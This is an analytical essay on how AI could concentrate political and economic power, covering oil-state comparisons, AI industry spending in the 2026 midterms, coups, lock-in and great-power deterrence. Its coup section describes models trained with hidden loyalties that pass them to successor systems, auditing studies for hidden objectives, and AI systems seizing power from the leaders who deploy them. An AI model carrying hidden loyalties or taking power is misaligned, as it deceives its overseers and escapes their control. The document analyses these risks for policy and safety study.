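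These are good reasons to doubt that everyone would lose power, but they hardly apply to most people. The poorer half of American households own very little, so capital income would not protect them much. The critique accepts this and predicts that power will concentrate among a few owners, executives and officials. It also concedes that they would not have to plan this, since they could just let the market run. Even the rich may not keep power just by owning capital. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge, who notes that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting with most of the wealth.

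Truthful AI advisers could help. *Building Political Superintelligence* makes the optimistic case that they could make representatives more faithful to their voters and institutions more responsive. But good advice is useful only to people who can act on it. Even if an adviser correctly tells a citizen that the country needs new tax laws, the citizen still has only one vote to help bring them about.

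The critique also suggests waiting, since a slow problem leaves time to understand it. Waiting works when people can still correct their mistakes later, but it is riskier here because voters would be asking for a share of AI's income after they had lost the power to strike. Matthew Barnett, commenting on the online version of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, objects more fundamentally that a peaceful decline in relative power need not be bad. Few people regret the decline of the aristocracy. But the aristocrats' descendants became equal citizens of the new society, and it is uncertain whether the people who lose power to AI would have the same outcome.

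### The comparison with oil states

Oil states are the closest thing to a historical test, because their governments can raise money without taxing many workers. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that labour-replacing AI would give governments and companies the same incentives as oil does, because educating or employing people would earn them no return. They suggest tracking the sources of public revenue as a warning sign. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

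The evidence that oil harms democracy is disputed. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He found that countries that exported more oil relative to GDP were less democratic, holding income, religion and earlier regime constant. A country as reliant on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait would score about 1.5 points lower on a ten-point democracy scale. His results suggested that oil had this effect through low taxes and generous spending, which reduced the demand for representation, and through larger security forces.

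Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) thought that this design could confuse the effect of oil with that of whatever else made such countries undemocratic. Many had weak institutions before they produced any oil. Haber and Menaldo tracked as many as 168 countries, with data from as early as 1800 to 2006, and tested whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. They found no such effect, and in many of their tests more resource income went with slightly more democracy.

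Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the long period hides a change in who profited from oil. Foreign companies kept much of the profit until governments nationalised the industry in the 1970s. Reanalysing Haber and Menaldo's data, they found that oil made transitions to democracy less likely only after nationalisation. If they are right, the harm comes from money that rulers control, not from the resource itself.

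The analogy with AI is weakest here, because private companies own the leading AI systems and a government receives only what it can tax. The present arrangement looks more like oil before the 1970s, with companies rather than rulers gaining the independence. Oil states also sell mainly to foreigners, while an AI company needs customers at home as long as ordinary people have money to spend. Holmes points out that data centres need land, water, electricity and local permission, so neighbours have a say that they rarely get over an offshore oil field.

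The oil analogy understates the danger in other ways. Oil revenue can pay soldiers, but AI could replace them. Oil also runs out eventually, which gives a ruler some reason to educate people for other work. AI may keep improving, so a ruler who relies on it may not have that reason.

Outcomes also differ widely among oil states. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which were both very poor around 1970 and had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014. By 2010 Oman had cut child deaths from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while Equatorial Guinea had cut them only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers shared the money where they feared revolt. Drago and Laine do not find this reassuring, because AI could make revolt much harder. Norway, which shares its oil wealth widely, had a stable democracy and a competent civil service before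 it found oil. The institutions a country has when the money arrives therefore seem to matter at least as much as where the money comes from.

### Local institutions and existing wealth

Myerson argues that AI could concentrate power in ways that undermine democracy unless countries strengthen democracy's local foundations. According to his earlier theoretical work, voters in a country with only national offices may tolerate a corrupt leader because they have no evidence that a challenger would be better. A mayor or governor who spends public money honestly provides that evidence and becomes a credible rival. If AI lets a few people direct huge organisations from one place, local leaders may have fewer decisions on which to prove themselves.

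He also suggests taxing AI to subsidise education. A firm that trains an employee may have to pay her more afterwards, because she can take her skills elsewhere. Firms don't face this extra cost with AI, so they may train too few people, which would shrink the educated middle class that he thinks helped democracy to spread.

Paul Krugman argues in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy* (2026) that the damage from AI depends on how unequal a country already is. He thinks the America of the 1950s and 1960s, with its steep taxes and strong antitrust policy, would probably have contained AI's harms. Wealth is much more concentrated today, which he sees as both a cause and an effect of policies that favour the rich, so he expects AI to worsen that concentration unless it provokes a public backlash. In a New York Times essay quoted in *How long can democracy withstand the assault of AI?* (2026), Jennifer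 Harris writes that the economist Gabriel Zucman told her 19 households had gained $1.8 trillion in two years. If they spent 1% of that on politics, it would come to $18 billion, more than all candidates, parties and outside groups spent on the 2024 federal elections.

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) provide the best-known evidence that the rich already get their way. They studied 1,779 proposed policy changes in the United States between 1981 and 2002. Governments adopted about 45% of the changes that four-fifths of affluent Americans supported, but only 18% of those that one-fifth supported. Once the researchers accounted for the views of the affluent and of interest groups, the average voter's view made almost no difference. Critics found that these statistics exaggerate the gap in influence between rich and middle-income Americans, who agreed on about 90% of the proposals. When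 the two groups disagreed, the rich got their way only 53% of the time. American politics therefore fell short of oligarchy in those years, but the data end before the largest technology fortunes existed.

### What AI money bought in 2026

Lobbying is the older route to influence. OpenAI's disclosed spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, while Meta spent about $24 million in 2024. By 2026 the industry was spending far more on elections, mostly through super PACs, which are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* describes two opposing networks.

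| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Light federal rules | Stricter oversight |
| Backers include | Marc Andreessen, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman | Anthropic, its co-founder Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate does not show that it had more influence, because many of its candidates held safe seats. A hypothetical donor who backed 40 candidates with a 95% chance of winning each and eight with a 50% chance would expect 42 winners even if the donations changed no votes.

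Candidates backed by AI money did badly in contested races. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. The most heavily backed was Senator Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points. She received between $4.1 million and $4.8 million from AI-linked groups, depending on the report. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by crypto and AI money lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. The two industries spent $74.7 million on losing campaigns and $28.3 million on winning ones. But the crypto industry spent more than $64 million of the losing money on one race, for the Senate in Ohio. Without Ohio, the two industries spent more on winners than on losers, so these totals are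 very weak evidence about AI money.

The results also reflect a national swing, so Republicans backed by AI companies might have lost anyway. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress and that opposition to data centres helped to shape key races. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Elon Musk spent about $224 million in Texas, where Democrats won nearly every statewide race.

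Money may work better in primaries, where voters cannot go by party label. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) reviewed 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising persuade almost nobody in American general elections, though they found signs of larger effects in primaries. Leading the Future seems to have reached the same conclusion, since it put $27.4 million, about half of its total, into primaries, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. The group spent $8 million of that opposing Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and was running for Congress. Bores lost even though Public First spent $15 million to help him, so the better-funded side lost this contest too.

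That contest also shows how much the debate over regulating AI now depends on money from the AI industry. Voters who wanted strict rules had a well-funded ally largely because one AI company and its founders disagreed with another company's founders. If the companies came to agree, those voters might lose that ally.

Donors can help a candidate win an election and still not get the policies they want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then endorsed state AI regulation that the group's funders oppose. But donors can gain access to politicians without persuading any voters. In another experiment by Kalla and Broockman, congressional offices were three to four times as likely to offer a meeting with a senior official when they knew the people asking were donors.

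Access is most useful for blocking legislation. A federal AI law must pass the House, normally needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and can be vetoed by the president. A company that prefers no regulation needs to win at only one of these stages. Fear can also stop a bill from being introduced, if legislators avoid the subject because of what happened to Bores. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* quotes a campaigner who says this intimidation was the group's purpose. Election results cannot show how many legislators stayed quiet for this reason.

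### How much power voters showed

Public reaction suggests voters can still make AI companies retreat. NDTV Profit reports an exit poll in which two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Another exit poll found that 56% considered AI and data centres a "crucial" or "major" factor in their choice. In a Gallup survey in March, 71% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their area, and by November 43 cities had voted to restrict them. These votes directly hinder developers, who need somewhere to build if they are to expand their computing capacity.

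*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes AI super PACs changing tactics before election day after meeting hostility from both parties. Miller and colleagues report that both networks largely stopped directly supporting candidates in most general elections. Brockman cancelled a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees protested, so workers inside an AI company also still had leverage.

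This is the kind of resistance that Jedlička expects, and it counts against any claim that voters have already lost control. It is weaker evidence about the future, because everyone involved still had a vote, most had an income, and OpenAI still needed the employees who objected. *Gradual Disempowerment* is about what happens after those things stop being true. The elections also tested whether voters can remove politicians and block buildings, which is easier than writing a law and making companies obey it.

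### Signs of a loss of democratic control

Companies lobby, donate and often get their way even in healthy democracies. An analyst therefore needs signs that distinguish this ordinary influence from a situation in which voters could no longer overrule companies.

| What to watch | Ordinary lobbying | Loss of democratic control |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | Well-funded candidates sometimes lose, and policy changes when they do | AI policy stays the same whoever wins |
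| AI laws | Companies delay or weaken bills | Companies ignore laws, and the government cannot afford to punish them |
| Public revenue | Companies bargain over tax rates | A few AI companies pay most taxes and can veto the budget |
| Government decisions | Officials take advice from suppliers | No official can explain or reverse what a supplier's system decides |
| Public order | Companies sell equipment to the police | Machines enforce orders that people would have refused |

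Several signs that economic power is becoming political power can be measured now. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of GDP that AI systems produce, the role of AI in drafting laws and in lobbying, and how much elections and other democratic processes still affect outcomes. For the last measure, researchers could repeat Gilens and Page's study on AI bills alone to see whether public support makes a bill more likely to be adopted. In *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet note that the legal standards for reviewing an agency's decisions still assume a human official who can give reasons. Court cases could therefore show whether an agency has lost control of its decisions, because it would repeatedly fail to produce such an official.

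No single sign would show that AI companies' economic power has become political power. Norway gets nearly a third of its revenue from oil and remains a democracy, so dependence on one industry is not enough evidence. Nor is the failure of a popular bill, since the Senate can block one without any help from AI companies. The evidence would be stronger if a clear majority won elections and passed a law, but the government could not enforce it. The Congress elected in November 2026 may provide an early test. If it passes an AI law, the important evidence will be whether companies comply when compliance is expensive, and whether the government can do without their services while it forces them to comply.

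## Judging whether a small group could take control

A small group could take control by seizing a government through force or deceit, or by growing so rich that no government could restrain it. Nobody has yet done either with AI, so the evidence comes from past coups and failed democracies, and from arguments about what AI would change.

### What counts as extreme power concentration

The 80,000 Hours profile defines extreme power concentration only by who makes the important decisions, regardless of how long their control lasts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the profile, similarly defined it in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi as a small elite having de facto control of political and economic decisions worldwide. Under Stead and Hobbs's stricter test, AI must help a small group acquire power, the group must use that power to severely disempower most people, and the result must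 become so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it.

A group that ruled the world for five years and then fell would meet 80,000 Hours' definition but not Stead and Hobbs's, so any estimate of the risk depends on which definition is used. If an analyst gives a group a 4% chance of gaining such control, and a 50% chance of keeping it permanently once gained, the analyst should report a risk of 4% under 80,000 Hours' definition and at most 2% under Stead and Hobbs's.

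Neither definition covers a coup in a single country, because other governments would still make their own decisions. 80,000 Hours treats such a coup as a possible step towards world control, especially in the United States or China if that country also led in AI. A national coup is much more likely than world control, and it is the only one of these events that has happened before.

### Why taking power has needed many people

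A coup can start with very few people. 80,000 Hours cites the 60 troops who removed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and the ten soldiers who carried out Ghana's coup in 1981. They succeeded because the rest of the army did not stop them. The political scientist Naunihal Singh explains this by treating coups as coordination games, in which each officer wants to be on the winning side and so does what he expects the others to do. Plotters who seize the radio station and announce that they have won can therefore win, because officers who believe them will side with them. In Gabon in the 1960s, 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba, but French troops restored him within days.

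Soldiers and citizens can also make a coup fail by refusing to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners had tanks in central Moscow, but the special forces they wanted to storm the Russian parliament refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers moved slowly and avoided violence, crowds got in their way, and legislators voted the decree down within hours.

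Large plots are also hard to keep secret. If each plotter independently has a 2% chance of giving the plan away, a plot of ten people has an 82% chance of staying secret (0.98¹⁰), but a plot of a hundred has only a 13% chance.

Rulers still need other people after they take power. Stead and Hobbs point out that heads of state have depended on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could turn against them, and that company leaders have depended in much the same way on boards and senior executives.

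### How AI could remove that check

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group could replace these people with AI systems. The simplest way is for a head of state to have military AI systems built to obey him instead of the law. Officials could present this as the ordinary chain of command, and the flaw would show only when he gave an illegal order. A human soldier might refuse such an order, but an AI system would refuse only if its developers had designed it to.

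Armies are still far from this point. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, cited by 80,000 Hours, give a 30% chance that a G20 country will field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030. One such weapon would not replace an army, and plotters with a few automated units would still face soldiers who could fight back.

A model could also have a hidden loyalty, meaning it appears to work normally while secretly serving a particular person or group. Someone with influence over its training would have to put it there. If the model then helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, until governments and armies were using systems that secretly served that person or group. 80,000 Hours notes that researchers have already trained models with hidden objectives, but that these are basic and easy to detect.

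Detection is easier when investigators can see more. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. A plotter inside a company might be able to deny outsiders that access. If the company were also far ahead in AI, outsiders might lack AI systems good enough to help them investigate.

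Hidden loyalties could also work through advice, without force. 80,000 Hours imagines a company called Apex whose models run a government council's analysis and security. When the president proposes blocking an Apex merger, the council's economic models predict collapse, citizens' own AI advisers defend the merger, and the proposal is dropped. Over time, Apex's executives get their way on every major decision. The scenario assumes that nobody builds an independent model good enough to check the advice. That assumption seems doubtful while several developers compete, but more reasonable if a government has combined them into one project for security reasons.

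The remaining danger that Davidson and colleagues describe is exclusive access. A group that alone could use much more capable systems might outplan, outpersuade or hack everyone else. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that this route is the most speculative. It depends largely on automated AI research giving one developer an enormous lead. In a survey that 80,000 Hours cites, the median AI researcher put the chance of explosive progress within two years of human-level AI at 20%.

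All these routes weaken the check that comes from needing many people to cooperate. Any one of a thousand soldiers might refuse an order, but a thousand copies of one model will probably all obey or all refuse. Whether AI makes coups easier therefore depends heavily on a few decisions about how to train it. A model that reliably refused illegal orders could make an automated army harder to misuse than a human one.

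### How often coups and democratic breakdowns happen

The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. Of the coups that were attempted, 54% succeeded. Including the conspiracies lowers the success rate to 41%, and the true rate is probably lower because the data omit plots that were never discovered.

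*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) introduced a narrower dataset, which Powell and Thyne have kept updating. It counts only illegal and overt attempts by the military or other state elites to unseat the sitting executive, and an attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. A version of these data has 491 attempts since 1950, half of them successful. It covers more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), so the average attempt rate is about 4% a year. But eleven countries account for almost a third of the attempts, including 23 in Bolivia, so very few countries have a rate close to the average.

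These definitions leave out some of the takeovers that AI might enable. A president who uses automated forces to stay in office is not unseating the executive, and the head of an AI company who seizes power is not part of the state. Neither takeover would count as a coup in Powell and Thyne's data.

Data on how democracies end provide some of the missing evidence. *Is democracy in danger?* (Treisman, 2021) compares several databases. In the Polity data, which go back to the early 1800s, coups ended 44% of failed democracies, and elected leaders who dismantled democracy from within ended 49%. In Freedom House's data, which begin in 1972, the figures are 23% and 76%. Treisman attributes elected leaders' larger share in the later data to a sharp fall in coups, and finds no historically unusual rise in takeovers from within.

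Treisman found that a country's income and length of experience with democracy best predicted whether its democracy survived. He estimated that a democracy with the income and history of the United States had an extremely low chance of breaking down, far lower than that of any democracy that had failed. Stanford FSI's *The Global Democratic Decline Revisited*, a summary of his analysis, adds that a decline in the quality of American democracy is still quite plausible.

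Some political scientists think such estimates are too comforting. *Democracy’s Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026), an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that older, historically grounded theories would have predicted backsliding in Western countries, especially the United States. *Why Democracies Survive*, from the same journal, warns against overestimating the danger by reasoning from Fascist Italy and Nazi Germany, which are famous because they were exceptional.

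Even a record with no successful coups doesn't rule out some risk. If 25 rich, long-established democracies had each gone 75 years without a successful coup, the record would cover 1,875 country-years. The statistical "rule of three" would then give an upper limit on the annual rate, at 95% confidence, of about 3 ÷ 1,875, or 0.16%. At that rate, each country would have about a 3% chance of a successful coup over twenty years. The true risk could be far lower, but the record alone can't establish that.

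### Whether the record applies to a world with AI

Treisman says that his forecasts hold only if current trends and mechanisms persist, but nobody knows exactly why rich democracies last. AI may change little if they last because courts, legislatures and local governments can each block a would-be dictator. But if they last because a modern economy needs the cooperation of millions of educated people, AI could remove that protection. A country that tripled its income by replacing workers with AI would look safer in a model like Treisman's, even though its government would need its people less.

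The best argument for trusting the historical record is that established democracies mostly survived tanks, radio and mass surveillance, which all gave small groups new ways to control large populations. But these technologies still needed many people to run them. A sensible estimate for the next few years might therefore start close to the historical rate and rise as armies and government offices actually replace people with AI. Forecasts of what AI might do later are a much weaker reason to raise the estimate now.

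### Whether one actor could outgrow the rest of the world

A group might also gain control without breaking any law, if its economy grew much faster than everyone else's for long enough. Suppose a company or country produces 1% of world output and grows by 30% a year, while everyone else grows by 3%. After t years, its share s of world output follows from

s ÷ (1 − s) = (0.01 ÷ 0.99) × (1.30 ÷ 1.03)^t

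The actor's share of world output reaches half when the right-hand side equals 1, which takes ln 99 ÷ ln(1.30 ÷ 1.03), or about 20 years. It reaches 99% after about 40 years. For the first decade the actor would look large but manageable, since it would produce only 9% of world output in year ten. Everyone else would also grow richer, because 3% annual growth more than triples output in 40 years.

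The result is very sensitive to the growth rates.

| Assumption | Years to half of world output | Years to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| As stated | 20 | 40 |
| Others copy the actor and grow 10% a year | 28 | 55 |
| Others copy it more fully and grow 20% a year | 57 | 115 |
| Shortages slow the actor to 10% a year after a decade | 44 | 114 |
| Taxes cut the actor's growth to 15% a year | 42 | 83 |

No economy has come close to growing by 30% a year for decades. At that rate, the actor alone would produce about 360 times today's world output by year 40. If energy use rose in proportion, the world would need around 7,000 terawatts, up from 20 today, or about 4% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Energy use could grow more slowly than output, but land, metals and the time it takes to build factories would also limit growth.

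Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives a reason why growth might nevertheless become very fast. AI and robots would let a country turn output into more workers, who would produce more output, so the growth rate itself could rise with the size of the economy. If growth is proportional to size, output follows

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. Suppose two closed economies start at 60 and 40. By the time the formula sends the larger one towards infinity, the smaller has only tripled, to 120. Real economies would reach physical limits long before that, and Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

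Trade is the first problem for this argument, because countries that trade freely grow together. If the United States cut itself off with only its current quarter of world output, the rest of the world could keep trading and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Forethought thinks an AI leader might get there, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. But no country is self-sufficient. Advanced chips, for example, require specialised machines and materials from many countries, so the leader would have to accept lower output for a time or separate gradually.

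Forethought considers imitation a harder objection to answer. Poorer countries have often grown faster than rich ones by copying what others invented, and competitors can buy a robot and take it apart. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad. If an AI system directed workers in German factories to build better robots, for example, Germany would then have both the robots and the knowledge of how to make them. To stop this, a government would have to block its own companies' most profitable sales. In the online discussion of the essay, one reader replies that leaks would become rare once AI systems held all the sensitive knowledge, because there would be no employees to bribe or recruit as spies. That would protect secret research, but competitors could still learn from products they can buy and inspect.

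Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying it. It thinks the most likely version is a group of allies, led by the United States, that extends today's chip export controls against authoritarian countries. Such a group would include many governments, so it would concentrate power much less than a single ruler would.

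A single company would find it harder. Forethought imagines one with a temporary monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion, so the company's capital would have to double every month to exceed that within nine months ($1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion). Forethought estimates that such capital would at first double about once a year, which would give competitors and governments nine years to respond, although a later note to the essay calls faster doubling more plausible.

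Governments would probably intervene before then. Forethought deliberately leaves out military intervention, but a company's data centres and factories are on some country's land, and the state can tax them, seize them or cut off their electricity. The English East India Company ruled much of India with an army of more than 200,000 men, but it depended on Parliament for its powers, and the British government took over its territories in 1858. Confiscation works only while the state is stronger than the company. It also gives the assets to whoever runs the state, so a president could become the danger instead of the company.

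Space might remove some of these limits later. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever first captured much of the rest could have far more resources than all its rivals. Even if each country took only a share in proportion to its economy, a country with a temporary lead could make that lead permanent. Both 80,000 Hours and Forethought are unsure whether arriving first would give any lasting advantage, because a follower might develop faster spacecraft or take territory from the leader.

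### Why control might last

Most dictators who lose power lose it to people close to them. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who fell by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 (68%), while popular uprisings removed only 32. A ruler who replaced his generals and officials with AI systems that obeyed him would remove the main cause of such downfalls.

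The other causes could weaken too. Strikes and mutinies would have little effect if machines did the work and the fighting. A dictator's death often starts a struggle over who comes next, but 80,000 Hours suggests that a government run by AI systems could keep following his wishes after he died. If one regime controlled the whole world, no foreign enemy could defeat it, and its people would have no freer country to compare it with. Stead and Hobbs warn that even with several powerful states, a society might come to depend so completely on the regime's AI systems that removing them would do more immediate harm than living under them.

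For control to be permanent, a regime's annual chance of falling would have to become extremely small. A regime with a 5% chance of falling each year has less than a 1% chance of lasting a century. Cutting the annual risk to 0.5% raises the chance of lasting a century to 61%, but the regime would still probably fall within 140 years. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could reduce the risk much further, because digital systems can store a set of values exactly, keep many copies and correct any that change.

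However, even perfectly copied instructions have to be interpreted. A dead ruler's AI systems would face situations he never imagined, and they might reach different conclusions about what he would have wanted. If several of them controlled weapons, they could fight for control as human successors do. Giving a single system the final say would avoid that, but any mistake in its design would also become permanent.

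### What could stop an attempt

Competition between AI developers is the most obvious obstacle at present to a small group taking control. If one group tried to hack, persuade or outplan everyone else, people with comparable systems would resist. This protection could disappear if one developer pulled far ahead or a government merged the developers. It also protects less against a head of state, who might control automated forces without having better AI than anyone else.

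Plotters would also have to act while other people still held power. As long as armies were only partly automated, human commanders would have their own weapons, courts could rule against the plotters, and engineers could switch off the machines. 80,000 Hours adds that most powerful people would lose from a takeover, so they have good reason to prevent one. But they might not recognise it in time, particularly if each step looked like an ordinary purchase or a response to a foreign threat. Hadshar argues in her interview that such gradual changes deserve as much attention as coups.

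A leader might also distrust his own AI, because systems that replace soldiers might not hand over the power they seize. In the online discussion of the work by Davidson and colleagues, one commenter argues that an attempted coup would make it much easier for AI systems to take power for themselves, because the leader would have to trust them and could not easily use people to control them. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but rulers have taken similar risks before. Roman emperors kept the Praetorian Guard even though it had murdered several of their predecessors. If the AI systems did turn on the leader, the result could be worse for everyone else than a human dictatorship.

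Discussing the danger could also increase it. 80,000 Hours worries that publicity could give ambitious people the idea of seizing power, and that people who expect their rivals to do so might try first. The risk would be greatest if rival groups each believed that a takeover was easy and that whoever moved first would win. 80,000 Hours therefore favours calmer language and work on transparency over detailed accounts of how a takeover might happen.

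Secrecy also has risks, because voters and legislators cannot guard against something they have never heard of. Measures meant to prevent a takeover by one group can help another group carry one out. For example, closer government supervision of AI companies makes a takeover by a company's executives harder, but gives officials the access they would need to attempt one.

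## Assessing the balance of power between states

A country with much better AI than its rivals could gain military and economic strength, and its rivals' fear of this could lead to conflict. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, gave the US Senate a checklist of five dangers: a decisive new weapon, a broader shift in national power, dangerous weapons in the hands of non-experts, AI systems acting on their own, and instability as countries race each other. The balance between states depends mostly on the shift in power and the instability it causes. A decisive weapon matters here because it is the fastest way for power to shift.

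### How AI could shift national power

Mitre argues that how widely a state adopts a technology affects its military power more than whether it invented the technology first. AI could also change which kinds of forces win. Better analysis of sensor data makes submarines and missile launchers easier to find, and large numbers of cheap autonomous drones could beat a few precise weapons.

RAND divides the competition between countries into five races: to develop the most advanced AI, use it in the armed forces, adopt it across the economy, dominate the international market for it, and manage its risks. A country can lead in one and trail in another, so test scores for the best models are a poor measure of national power. Karl Mueller suggests in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that China might let American companies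 reach human-level AI first, then copy their results and put them to use faster.

In the same collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear weapons limit what any such advantage can achieve. North Korea's population is 7% of that of the United States and its economy is tiny, yet its nuclear weapons make invading it extremely dangerous. To change this, AI would have to let a country destroy all of an opponent's nuclear weapons at once or stop every one from reaching its target.

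*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a game-theory paper, gives a formula for how valuable victory must be before a nuclear first strike is worth trying. If π is the chance of disarming the opponent, D the damage from retaliation and I the cost of the attack, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the threshold at

V = [I + (1 − π) × D] ÷ π

Suppose the attacker must destroy 300 launchers, D is 100 and I is 1. If each launcher independently has a 99% chance of being destroyed, the chance of destroying them all (π) is only 5% (0.99³⁰⁰), and victory would have to be worth nearly 2,000 to justify attacking. At 99.9% per launcher, π rises to 74% and the required value falls to about 36. A small gain in reliability could therefore make an attack much easier to justify, which is why governments worry about AI that finds hidden launchers. Fearon replies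 that nobody could test such an attack beforehand, so a leader would not know whether the chance per launcher was 99% or 99.9%. The opponent could also add decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or smuggle some into the attacker's country.

The paper argues that a race to human-level AI would be less stable than a nuclear standoff, because the winner would dominate so completely that the loser could not retaliate. Fearon's argument applies here too, since a loser with hidden nuclear weapons could still destroy cities. But this threat of retaliation protects only countries that have such weapons or a reliable ally with them. Fearon accepts that AI could help an army take territory from a country without nuclear weapons, or less important territory from one that has them. He also thinks better surveillance and targeting would probably favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground.

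### Why a rival might act before it falls behind

War destroys things that both sides value, so two rational governments should usually prefer a deal. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's 1995 explanation of why they sometimes fail to reach one. Each side may have private information about its strength, and a side that is growing stronger may be unable to promise credibly that it will honour the deal later. Delaney considers this second obstacle, the commitment problem, more serious for AI.

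Suppose two states dispute a region worth 100. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war today, and fighting would leave each of them 10 worse off. War is therefore worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each state, and both would prefer any division that gave each more than 40.

Now suppose that AI will raise one state's chance of winning to 90% next year. War will then be worth 90 − 10 = 80 to that state, so it will leave its rival at most 20. The rival does better by fighting now, which is worth 40. The rising state could promise to keep dividing the region equally, but nothing would make it keep the promise once it had the advantage.

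Whether the two states fight depends on the size of the shift in power compared with the losses from war. If AI raised the stronger state's chance of winning to only 65%, the rival might still get as much as 45 by waiting, and the two could avoid war. If each side would lose 60 in a war, as it might in a nuclear one, fighting now would be worth −10 to the rival, so it would do better to give up the whole region. A covert cyberattack risks such small losses for the attacker that a much smaller shift could justify it. Between nuclear powers, sabotage is therefore a more likely response to an AI lead than open war.

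The belief that AI will shift the balance of power can lead a rival to attack even if the shift would never have happened. If the rival gave the shift to 90% only a 50% chance, and expected an equal division otherwise, waiting would be worth at most 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 50 = 35, and it would still attack. Governments would find it hard to correct such beliefs because, as Delaney notes, satellites can reveal the size of a data centre but not the algorithms running inside it.

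*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as science fiction. They may also have no way to eliminate a rival's programme, and the two leaders in AI, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might do so again if it saw a rival's AI improving itself very rapidly.

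Researchers disagree about whether faster development would reduce or increase this danger. Sarah Kreps, in her essay for the RAND collection, argues that the greatest risk comes from a long period in which nobody knows what rivals can do, so a quick and open transition might be safer. Miles Brundage replies in his essay that speed encourages companies and countries to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument requires openness as well as speed, but a country that expects a decisive advantage has a strong reason to hide its progress.

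### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose that countries keep the peace by threatening to sabotage any rival's attempt to gain dominance through superintelligence. The sabotage would start with covert cyberattacks and escalate to missile strikes on data centres if necessary. Each country would expect this response and so would hold back. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM threatens an attack before the rival's project succeeds.

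Countries would first have to see what their rivals were doing. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that counting chips and data centres could mislead them, because progress also comes from better algorithms. DeepSeek's cheaply trained models, for example, surprised American officials in January 2025. Arnold adds that spies who monitor a project can also steal from it, so closer observation might speed up the race.

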